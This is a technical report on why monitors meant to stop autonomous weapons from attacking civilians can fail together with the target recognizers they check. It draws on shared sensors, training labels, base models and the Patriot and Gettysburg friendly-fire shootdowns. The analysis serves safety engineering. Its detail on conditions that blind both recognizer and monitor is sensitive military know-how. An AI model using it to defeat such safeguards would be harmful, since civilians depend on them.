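# Shared Blind Spots Between Target Recognizers and the Monitors Meant to Stop Them

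## What an inhibition monitor does and how it can fail with the recognizer

Some weapons find their own targets after launch by searching an area with a camera or radar. An onboard computer compares the sensor data with a stored description of what the weapon may attack. In newer designs, a *recognizer* makes this comparison. It labels an object in the sensor data as a target or not, and engineers train it on example images instead of writing rules. A trained recognizer can be wrong with no outward sign, so designers can add a second component, an *inhibition monitor* (monitor for short), which withholds or stops an engagement when it rates the recognizer's output as untrustworthy.

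The monitor is meant to safeguard *protected objects*, meaning any civilian or friendly person, vehicle or aircraft that the weapon must not attack. It helps them only if it works when the recognizer fails. This is hard to ensure because the two often share a sensor or training data, so whatever defeats one may defeat the other.

Learned recognizers are already used in combat. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The drones' maker says AI identified the targets inside an area that people had selected. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused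 by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which relays *New York Times* reporting.

### One engagement from start to finish

Sari's legal analysis, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), examines a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that its maker says uses deep learning to recognize targets. Before launch, people choose the category of object to attack (say, military trucks), decide that objects in this category are lawful targets, build the software profile that represents the category, and set how certain a match must be. The weapon then searches the area, detects candidate objects, classifies each one, chooses an individual target from those that qualify, tracks it, and confirms the match before striking.

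When a weapon with a monitor flies over a bus on a road, its camera delivers a grid of pixel values. The recognizer marks a patch of that grid as an object and outputs a label with a score, perhaps "military truck, 0.98". If the score exceeds the threshold that people set before launch, the weapon has a proposed target. The monitor then runs its own check on the image, the recognizer's internal values or another sensor, depending on its design. If the check passes, the weapon proceeds to attack, though the recognizer and monitor may be able to repeat their work on new images while there is still time to turn away. If the check fails, the monitor inhibits the engagement, and the weapon continues searching, aborts or hands the decision to an operator.

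How much can go wrong at the labelling step depends on what the recognizer measures. Sari's other example is the Harpy, an older Israeli munition that finds air-defence radars by their emissions. It compares each signal with a library of known hostile radars and breaks off the attack if the radar goes silent. That abort rule is a very simple inhibition, and it relies on the same feature that makes the object a target. A camera-based recognizer has no such direct signal. It relies on learned proxy features, patterns of shape and texture that correlated with "military truck" in the training images, and its reliability depends on how well those patterns track what makes an object a lawful target.

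### Why a trained recognizer can be confidently wrong

Older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on if-then rules, so an engineer can trace afterwards why an input led to a particular output. In an April 2026 paper, the American policy group ARI contrasts these systems with learned models, whose decision rules nobody writes. A learned model is typically a neural network, which is a long series of calculations with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values until the outputs match the labels on the examples, which leaves open what the network will do with an image unlike them.

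The score that comes with the label is little help, and the arithmetic shows why. For each class *i* the network computes a raw score *z*ᵢ, and a last step called softmax turns the raw scores into numbers that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the classes are military truck, tank and car, and the bus yields raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. Softmax gives "military truck" 0.98. This figure reflects only how far "military truck" leads the other two labels. It doesn't measure whether the image resembles anything in the training data, and "bus" was never on the list. Designers can add a class for everything else, but the network has to learn that class from examples too. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), notes more generally that softmax merely normalizes scores and often yields overconfident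 predictions.

The usual remedy is to test the recognizer and then keep it to its *validated conditions*, the range of weather, terrain, objects and sensor states in which it has passed its tests. Outside that range, it can perform much worse. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors, trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway, with snow, rain and vehicles half hidden by trees. The best came close to an average precision of 30%, on a scale where 100% would mean finding every object with no false detections. To include the civilian models at all, the researchers merged tanks, cars and buses into one "vehicle" class, which made the task easier because no model had to tell a bus from a military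 truck. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved the results from the air and worsened them on the ground. A recognizer with proper military training data should do much better, as the researchers also conclude.

Errors can also occur within the validated conditions, however. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three kinds of gap using the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions for which engineers built a European car. A rare European sign is inside them, but the training images hardly cover it. A third sign may appear often enough in the training images, but the network still fails to learn it because of how the engineers set up the training. Conditions can also change while the labels stay valid. At night, in fog thicker than anyone planned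 for, or when a loose mounting makes the camera shake, "truck" is still the right label for a truck, but the pixels that represent it have changed.

Testing can't close all these gaps beforehand because there are far too many possible images. Ferreira and colleagues give this as a main reason to add a monitor that works during operation. The monitor also has to leave the system usable. This can be difficult in a self-driving car, because braking hard on a motorway is itself dangerous. A weapon often has the easier option of doing nothing, though not when it is defending a ship from a missile attack.

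### The four outcomes

The monitor's decision matters once the recognizer has labelled something a target. There are then four possibilities.

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognizer right** (the object is a target) | False inhibition | Correct engagement |
| **Recognizer wrong** (the object is protected: a false target call) | Correct inhibition | Missed inhibition |

A *false target call*, which covers the whole bottom row, occurs when the recognizer labels a protected object as a target. A *missed inhibition* is the cell in that row where the monitor lets the call through and the weapon attacks the bus. A *false inhibition* blocks a legitimate engagement. The table leaves out cases where the weapon is wasted on a rock or a decoy.

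*Coverage* is the share of false target calls that the monitor stops, so it is calculated from the bottom row alone. The *joint failure rate* is the share of all encounters with protected objects that end in a missed inhibition. Its denominator includes the many buses that the recognizer correctly labelled as no target, which are not in the table. A weapon with a poor monitor can therefore have a low joint failure rate because its recognizer rarely errs in the test conditions. If the recognizer errs more often in dustier conditions, the poor monitor will let many of those errors through.

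### Why average accuracy misleads

A monitor's accuracy is the share of all decisions in the table that it gets right. If the recognizer is good, most of those decisions concern calls the recognizer got right. Accuracy therefore mostly reflects the top row, and very poor coverage may barely lower it.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) provides figures that can be used to work this out. The team, largely from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks to sort radar images of military vehicles into ten types, using simulated images with heavy noise added. They ran an out-of-distribution detector alongside each network to flag inputs unlike the training data. The detector measured the distance from the network's internal representation of a new image to that of the nearest reference image, and flagged the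 image if the distance exceeded a threshold that 99% of the reference images fell within.

On photographs of small objects and on pure noise the detector flagged every single image. Then came 1,345 real radar images of the same ten vehicle types. For four networks, the counts that Rainey and colleagues give work out as follows, if one treats the detector as a monitor that should block errors and pass correct calls:

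| Network | Errors flagged | Correct calls flagged | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47% | 23% | 68% | 69% |
| B | 47% | 26% | 69% | 80% |
| C | 23% | 14% | 74% | 81% |
| D | 56% | 29% | 69% | 87% |

For all four networks, a monitor that never flagged anything would be more accurate than the detector, but its coverage would be zero. Choosing among the four detectors by accuracy would select C, which catches the smallest share of errors.

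The errors here are confusions between one military vehicle and another, so the share of errors flagged is only a proxy for the share of false target calls a monitor would catch, and a different threshold would change the numbers. But the cause seems general, because the detector measures unfamiliarity, and the network often classifies unfamiliar images correctly. The detector flagged 48% to 92% of the simulated images without added noise, although the networks classified at least 91% of those images correctly. On a small set of real images from a steeper angle, it caught 86% to 100% of the errors but also flagged 71% to 95% of the correct calls, so a weapon with that monitor would almost never fire. Ferreira and colleagues argue for scoring monitors on the recognizer's actual errors instead of on how well they detect unusual inputs, and these figures support that.

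### Failing together

Low coverage may just mean that the monitor is weak in general, but it would be more worrying if the monitor were weak in the same conditions that mislead the recognizer.

A cloud of dust around a bus can make the recognizer and the monitor fail together. The dust blurs the row of windows and the low door, the features that separate a bus from a military truck, leaving a long box on wheels that the recognizer labels a truck. The monitor in this example checks the same image for signs of degradation such as speckle, glare or broken edges. But dust smooths the image, making it soft, even and slightly pale, much like the images the camera takes on any hazy morning, so the monitor's measurements all come out normal.

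This is a *common-cause failure*, in which two components fail because of one shared cause. The definition from the IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, adds that the failures would otherwise be considered independent. That makes them dangerous, because an engineer who tested the recognizer and the monitor separately, each on its own set of difficult images, could find both quite good and never learn that they fail on the same bus.

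*Common-mode failure* is a related term for two components failing in the same way at the same time, usually from a common cause. In the dust, both components err towards attack, so the failure is also common-mode. If the dust had instead made the monitor block everything, both components would still have failed from one cause, but in different ways, and the bus would have been safe. Both can also err towards attack for unrelated reasons, for example if dust misleads the recognizer while the monitor passes the image because somebody mistyped its threshold. Usage varies between fields. The IEC's general definition requires only the same failure mode and allows different causes, whereas the entry for nuclear installations in its online dictionary, Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), also requires a single cause.

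The direction of the failure matters most for a protected object, but the cause matters most to the engineer because a redesign can remove it. Making the recognizer and monitor different is an obvious first step, but it doesn't guarantee that they won't fail together. *Common Cause Failure Modes*, a NASA paper, warns that redundant systems are susceptible to common cause failures whether they are similar or dissimilar. For example, two quite different algorithms can both fail if they use images from the same dusty lens.

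### What is public about fielded weapons

Public accounts of fielded weapons describe simple abort rules, such as the Harpy's, and occasionally a recognizer. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), for example, reports that investigators found readable object-recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. But public accounts reveal very little about monitors that check a learned recognizer, and even less about how often those monitors fail, so much of the usable evidence comes from cars, aircraft and air defence.

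## Tracing what the recognizer and the monitor share

An engineer can find many shared causes on paper, before anyone has measured how often the recognizer and the monitor fail together. The engineer starts by listing, for each component, everything that went into building it and everything it needs in flight. Any item on both lists is a shared dependency, and for each one the engineer asks what single event involving it would defeat both components. In the dust example, the camera is on both lists, and the event is dust in front of it.

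### What car and aircraft safety analysis contributes

Safety engineers already do similar work for cars and aircraft. Part 9 of ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, sets requirements for a dependent-failure analysis (ISO, 2018). This analysis looks for failures that aren't statistically independent, meaning that knowing whether one occurred changes the probability of the other. It can be done top-down. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* describes how engineers do this for computer chips. They start from the violation of a safety goal, break it down into specific failures, and look for anything that could affect both a function and the mechanism guarding it, such as a shared resource or input. The weapon's safety goal is never to attack a protected object. It violates that goal when the recognizer makes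 a false target call and the monitor misses it, so the analysis concentrates on what could cause both errors together.

Common-mode analysis in ARP4761A, the SAE guidelines for assessing the safety of civil aircraft, checks whether failures assumed to be independent really are. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. If an accident requires two failures together, they may multiply the two probabilities only if the failures are independent. The analyst therefore checks each such pair for a shared requirement, design, production process, maintenance procedure or environment that would make them dependent.

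Both methods were developed for parts that break and designs that contain mistakes. Part 9 explicitly excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is faulty. But in the dust, the camera, the recognizer and the monitor all work as built, and the weapon still attacks the bus, so an analyst who kept strictly to the standard could clear the pair. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also separates faults from performance shortfalls. Technical measures can often deal with common causes of hardware and software faults, but for performance shortfalls, even sensors that work on different principles only reduce the common factors.

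Some researchers have stretched ISO 26262 to cover learned components. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives the example of two networks fed by one camera, whose corruption might make both fail. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) applies the standard's call for "diverse software design" to the type of model and the training data. That still leaves the analyst to ask about labels, image backgrounds, pretrained base models and internal features. A worksheet for the weapon could look like this:

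| Layer | Single event that could defeat both | Sign that they share it | Way to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and aperture | Dust, ice or glare on one lens | Both signal paths start at the same window | A second sensor behind its own window |
| Power and data links | A voltage dip freezes the monitor's last "pass" while the recognizer misreads a corrupted frame | One supply, clock or data bus serves both | Separate supplies and links; treat silence from the monitor as a block |
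| Preprocessing | A resizing step erases the bus's windows | Both read the same processed image | Raw sensor data and separate code for the monitor |
| Training images and labels | Nobody photographed the local buses, or annotators called them trucks | Same files, collection trips or labelling contractor | Separate collection and labelling |
| Pretrained base model | The base model ignores the feature that separates bus from truck | Same downloaded weights or a common ancestor | A base model with different training data |
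| Simulator | Simulated dust is thinner than real dust | Same rendering software or 3D vehicle models | Real images for at least one component |
| Development team | One mistaken idea of what a truck looks like enters both designs | Shared staff, reviewers or tools | Separate teams that must use different methods |
| Written requirements | The text doesn't say how to treat a bus in army paint | Both designs cite the same paragraph | Separate monitor requirements, written from the hazards |
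| Test set | The condition missing from training is also missing from the tests | Test and training images come from the same trips | Test images from other places and seasons |

The list may have to include equipment outside the weapon. A check that waits for a friendly aircraft's radio reply, as in the 2003 Tornado shootdown described in the next section, also depends on equipment in that aircraft. Separating the recognizer and the monitor in one row can also do little good if they still share another. For example, separate cameras don't help much if both networks were trained on the same photographs and learned to mistake buses for trucks.

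### Gaps in the data

Filling only part of a gap in the training data can make recognition worse for the vehicles still missing. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes. The images showed 40 types of civilian vehicle from several depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down). Shaya trained networks on all 40 types at 15° but on only 30 of them at 60°, then tested the other ten at 60°. The networks named those ten types correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60°. They mislabeled 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the 30 types they had seen at 60°.

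According to Shaya, the look of the angle had itself become a clue to the answer. A monitor with the same gap in its training data might not help, because it would have seen the other 30 types at 60° and an image at that angle would look quite familiar. To find such gaps, the engineer can tabulate both training sets by vehicle, angle, terrain and season and look for cells that are empty in both. The obvious remedy is to add new images for those cells. Shaya also proposes a simple rule that doesn't require a better network. The radar's angle is always known, so the system can compare it with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle and defer to a person when the difference is large. A monitor could use the same rule to decide when to inhibit. It would then check geometry instead of pixels, but it could only protect vehicles that someone had thought to include in the list of candidates.

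### Wrong labels

Suppose annotators label several hundred civilian flatbeds as military trucks. The recognizer learns to classify them as targets. A monitor trained on the same labels to predict the recognizer's errors learns that these classifications are correct, and a test that uses those labels scores both components as correct. Buying separate images for the monitor doesn't solve this if the same contractor labels them using the same instructions.

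There seem to be no public measurements of this effect in target recognition, so its size is hard to guess. A simple check is to have people who have not seen the existing labels relabel a sample, preferably using records of which vehicle was actually there, and then examine where the new labels differ from the old ones. The worrying disagreements are those where the recognizer and the monitor both match the old label.

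### Background shortcuts

A network learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, and sometimes that is the ground around the vehicle. Radar researchers have known about this for two decades, mainly from MSTAR, a public American set of images of ten military vehicles collected in the 1990s. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background clutter in each image contribute to the score of the correct class. Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution across eight networks, all of which still had above 92% accuracy on the test images.

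Shaya measured the same thing by blanking out parts of the images, for both MSTAR and the newer civilian set, ATRNet-STAR:

| Test images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In familiar scenes, a network can identify most vehicles from the background alone. In new scenes the background misleads it, and hiding the background raises accuracy by eight points. A monitor trained on the same images could also come to rely on the background. If trucks stood on gravel in those images, the recognizer may classify a bus on gravel as a truck, and the monitor may accept it as an ordinary one. Neither study tested a monitor, so the claim about monitors is an inference, but the evidence about recognizers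 comes directly from target recognition.

The MSTAR test images don't reveal the problem because they were taken on ground similar to that in the training images. Li and colleagues found that each vehicle type's brightness relative to its surroundings was much the same in both sets, so a network that relied on it lost little accuracy. Shaya's controls detect the problem with two extra training runs, one with the vehicle blanked out and one with only the vehicle showing. The engineer can run the same controls on the monitor. A monitor that still passes most calls with the vehicle blanked out is probably not checking the vehicle.

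Removing the reliance on clutter is harder. When Li and colleagues randomly varied the clutter's brightness during training, the networks relied on it less, but the larger ones still used its texture. Shaya suggests pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds but leaves testing this to later work.

### Shared base models

Developers usually fine-tune a base model, pretrained on a large general collection, on their own images rather than train a network from scratch. The base model that Shaya tried, SARATR-X, made background shortcuts worse even though it was made for radar. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR, against 73.3% for a network pretrained on photographs. The two were equally accurate on whole images, so the ordinary benchmark score didn't reveal the difference.

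If the recognizer and monitor share a base model, they can inherit the same weakness even when separate teams fine-tune them on separate data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the mathematics. Let *q* be the chance that a fine-tuned component misreads a particular image, given its base model. Averaged over possible base models, the chance that two components both misread the image is E[*q*²] if they share a base and (E[*q*])², which is never larger, if their bases were trained independently. Suppose components built on one base model in ten misread a certain bus 90% of the time, and components built on the others never do. Both components then misread the bus 8.1% of the time with a shared base (0.1 × 0.9²), ten times as often as the 0.8% with separate bases ((0.1 × 0.9)²). Repeating only the fine-tuning can't generally repair such a weakness.

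The size of the effect in practice is less clear. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, fine-tuned a range of base models on four unrelated image collections, including satellite pictures and handwritten digits. Base models that produced few errors on one collection tended to produce few on the others. This shows that a base model's quality carries over to the models fine-tuned from it, but not that those models fail on the same images. The experiments were also small, with 2,000 training images per collection.

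### Monitors that read the recognizer's internal values

Some monitors, like the detector that Rainey and colleagues tested, use the recognizer's internal values as input instead of the image. This requires little extra computation, and the internal values hold information that the final label omits, though not everything in the image. Let *h*(*x*) be the internal values that the recognizer computes from image *x*, and let *g* be whatever function the monitor applies to them. If the recognizer has already discarded the windows, so that *h*(bus) = *h*(truck), then *g*(*h*(bus)) = *g*(*h*(truck)) for every possible *g*, and training the monitor can't recover the windows. In practice the two sets of values would be close instead of identical, which leaves the monitor a little information for telling them apart.

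The dependency is easy to spot in a design diagram because the monitor's input comes from a layer of the recognizer. To remove it, designers must give the monitor its own path from the sensor, perhaps keeping the check on the recognizer's features as an extra.

Evidence on how much internal values help comes from language models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same statements and counted how often both accepted a false one. Both accepted 13% of false statements when judged by their written answers, and 9% when judged by simple classifiers trained on each model's internal values. The whole improvement came from better accuracy, because the errors were about as correlated as before (0.28 against 0.25, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors). Each classifier in a pair read a different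 model, and a monitor that reads the same network it checks would presumably be less independent.

A detector trained on the internal values could still rank the accepted statements by how likely they were to be shared errors, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar datasets, its score fell to 0.64–0.66. If visual features behave similarly, such a monitor would be weakest outside its training conditions, where it is most needed.

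### Whether separately built models fail separately

Buying the monitor from another company may not be enough to keep it from sharing the recognizer's blind spots. In Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller's model of software diversity, every input has a difficulty, which is the chance that a program built by a given method fails on it. Two teams that use the same method find the same inputs hard even if they never meet, so their programs tend to fail together. Different methods can have different hard inputs, and the two programs can then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) uses this model to warn against mistaking independent development for diversity.

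Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on a large scale. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. On Hugging Face's, with 349 models, it was 42% against 13%. A regression then estimated how much various factors add to this agreement, in percentage points:

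| Factor | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

(The last row adds up the separate and combined effects of the two models' accuracy.) Buying models from different developers therefore reduces shared errors a little, but buying two excellent models increases them. Part of the accuracy effect could be an artefact, because wherever the answer key is wrong, two good models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing an error. Supplier names clearly aren't a reliable guide to which models share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

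These percentages don't carry over to weapons. They describe which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong, while the joint failure rate depends on how often both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues measured that frequency, again for language models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements. With another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models also mattered, and a more different model isn't necessarily a good one to pair with.

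Rosales and colleagues compared 12 image classifiers on photographs with and without lines drawn across them. The lines reduced the accuracy of a small transformer, a newer type of network, from 81% to 55%. An older convolutional network with twice as many adjustable values fell from 78% to 40%, though the largest convolutional network held up nearly as well as the small transformer. They concluded that architecture matters more than size or accuracy. This supports trying a different architecture for the monitor, but the comparison shows only how far each model's accuracy fell, not whether two models err on different pictures.

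*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator and measured the average share of objects that both detectors in a pair got wrong, counting missed objects and false detections. The share was about 15% for pairs within the YOLO family and 7% for the best pair, which combined two different architectures. However, the worst pair, at 16%, also combined two architectures, so using different architectures does not guarantee fewer shared errors. Five different models on one camera shared fewer errors (4%) than one model on five cameras (10%). The cameras were identical and sat within 60 centimetres of the centre, so this result is not evidence against using a different kind of sensor.

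Training methods alone may not make networks independent either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concluded this after varying networks' training data, architecture and starting weights. For target recognition, it is reasonable to assume that two models share errors until someone has tested them on the same difficult images.

### Requirements, teams, simulators and test sets

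Ambiguous or difficult requirements can mislead people in the same way even if they never speak to each other. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs, written with five agent systems in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

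Most of the faults involved two of the fifteen launch conditions. Many programs computed the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. An ambiguous clause about angles caused other failures. Majority votes among three different programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. These programs were conventional code and processed no images, but a learned recognizer and its monitor also start from written definitions. Hiring a second team won't fix a vague definition of "military truck" if both teams work from it. The monitor's requirements should start from what the weapon must not hit, and somebody outside the recognizer team should write them.

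A simulator can hide a weakness in the monitor. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart whose safety monitor used lidar, a laser rangefinder, to cover the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance, but this never happened in the fully virtual simulator. If the same simulator supplies the recognizer's training images and the monitor's test cases, its errors affect both. The remedy is to repeat some of the tests with real hardware.

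Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend that the testing team be independent of the developers. The test images need to be independent of the training images too. Randomly splitting one image collection puts the same places, and sometimes nearly identical pictures, in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole scenes is a harder test. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the ATRNet-STAR scenes it was trained on, and 22.8% on the scenes excluded from training.

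## Shootdowns in which the identification check failed too

Air-defence crews have shot down friendly aircraft after both the classification and the identification check went wrong, and official inquiries have reconstructed two such cases in detail. In both, the systems classified radar tracks with programmed rules rather than a learned recognizer, and people decided to fire. The cases therefore can't show how often a neural network and its monitor would fail together, but an engineer can use the inquiries' approach to trace what the network and monitor both depend on.

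### Tornado ZG710

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot surface-to-air missile battery shot down the second of two RAF Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) is the public summary of the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when ZG710 began its descent from about 18,000 feet. Their display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery queried the track using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers with a code, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

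The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Because the criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, they were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The transponder was probably silent because its power supply had failed. It had worked when ground crew tested it before engine start, but they tested only Mode 4, the encrypted mode. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also reported no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during the mission. The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times, but some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The hidden fault therefore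 defeated two defences, the transponder itself and the procedure for flying home without IFF, which the crew didn't know they needed.

Poor communications on the ground were another shared cause. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of air traffic, which the inquiry thought would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder. The poor connection may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but it is unclear how much they would have helped, since a power failure that disabled Mode 4 could have disabled Mode 1 too.

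### A check that had become a criterion

The IFF query looks like a monitor, but the computer had already used the silence to label the track hostile. Let *P* mean that the flight profile fits a missile and *S* that no IFF reply arrives. Leaving out the other criteria, which don't change the argument, the rule was:

hostile = *P* and *S*

Anyone who then confirms the label by looking at the IFF result is asking whether *S* is true of a track for which *S* is already known to be true:

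Pr(*S* | *P* and *S*) = 1

The check passes every time, so its coverage is zero. Repeating the query could help only if the transponder fault came and went.

The IFF criterion was still useful. A Mode 4 reply from ZG710 would have prevented the classification, and replies presumably protected other aircraft that week. But engineers can underestimate the risk if they count the criterion twice. In an invented example, if 1 friendly flight in 1,000 fits the missile profile, 1 in 50 has a dead transponder, and the two are independent, the computer mislabels 1 friendly flight in 50,000. That figure already includes the IFF check, so an engineer who multiplies by 1/50 again gets 1 in 2.5 million, which is too optimistic by a factor of 50.

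When a recognizer uses programmed criteria, an investigator can read the list and find IFF on it. The same overlap is harder to see in a learned recognizer. If its inputs include a friendly-vehicle beacon, nobody has written down how heavily the network relies on it, so a monitor that checks the beacon may add a lot or almost nothing. It is safest to assume that the recognizer already uses some of the information in each of its inputs, which leaves less for a monitor to add by checking the same signal.

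Some evidence about ZG710 didn't depend on the transponder. The aircraft was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to the base, although the people who wrote them had not taken the Patriot positions into account. Its flight path was about to change, and the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had held fire a little longer. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

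Waiting is risky if the missile is real. A real anti-radiation missile doesn't answer IFF queries either, so a battery that held fire on every silent track couldn't defend itself. Tighter profile criteria would have avoided this mistake without using any of the minute. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry also asked for two measures that address the undetected fault: an IFF test with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning in all failure modes.

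### What a missing reply was worth

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the same war and rated the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But batteries also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, after classifying one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

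The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly". This was unsurprising, because many training exercises had shown the same thing. The board's members were puzzled that a lasting fix had never attracted enough support.

A poor reply rate changes what silence means. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, against nine ballistic missile engagements, which the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. Let *a* be the share of friendly aircraft that fail to answer a query. Missiles never answer, so among silent tracks there are

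4,000 × *a*

friendly aircraft for every missile. The public summary gives no value for *a*. If it was 1%, a silent track was still 40 times as likely to be a friend as a missile. If it was 20%, the ratio was 800 to 1. The flight profile then has to make up the difference, and a set of criteria broad enough to include a landing Tornado isn't well suited to that.

These odds are an average for ballistic missiles over the whole war, so they don't give the probability that the Patriot crew faced in their one minute. A battery under attack would have had reason to expect more missiles. But the odds do show why a check can be much better at confirming friendly aircraft than at identifying hostile ones. A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is nearly worthless as evidence that it is hostile if transponders are unreliable.

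The failure rate also depends on the number of encounters. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, two shootdowns would be a joint failure rate of one in a million, which might look excellent in a test report.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the crew of the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg made a similar mistake with more sources of information available. The ship was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose group was under attack by drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. Shortly after the carrier's aircraft had struck Houthi targets, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two returning F/A-18 fighters for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile destroyed the aircraft. The second missile missed the other jet by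 about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

The Navy released its investigation, with many redactions, in December 2025. A friendly jet could identify itself to the ship automatically through IFF or Link 16, a radio network over which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Both were working poorly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators as finding "numerous losses of Link 16" in the days and hours before the shootdown. The ship's IFF had several intermittent faults, including old replies that stayed on the display. The crew had also reduced the coverage of the ship's main air-search radar so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on the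 ship's displays as "unknown".

Several members of the watch teams told investigators that IFF trouble was frequent, and Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group had left it essentially unaddressed for weeks. But the watch in the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs combat, changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know IFF was malfunctioning. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

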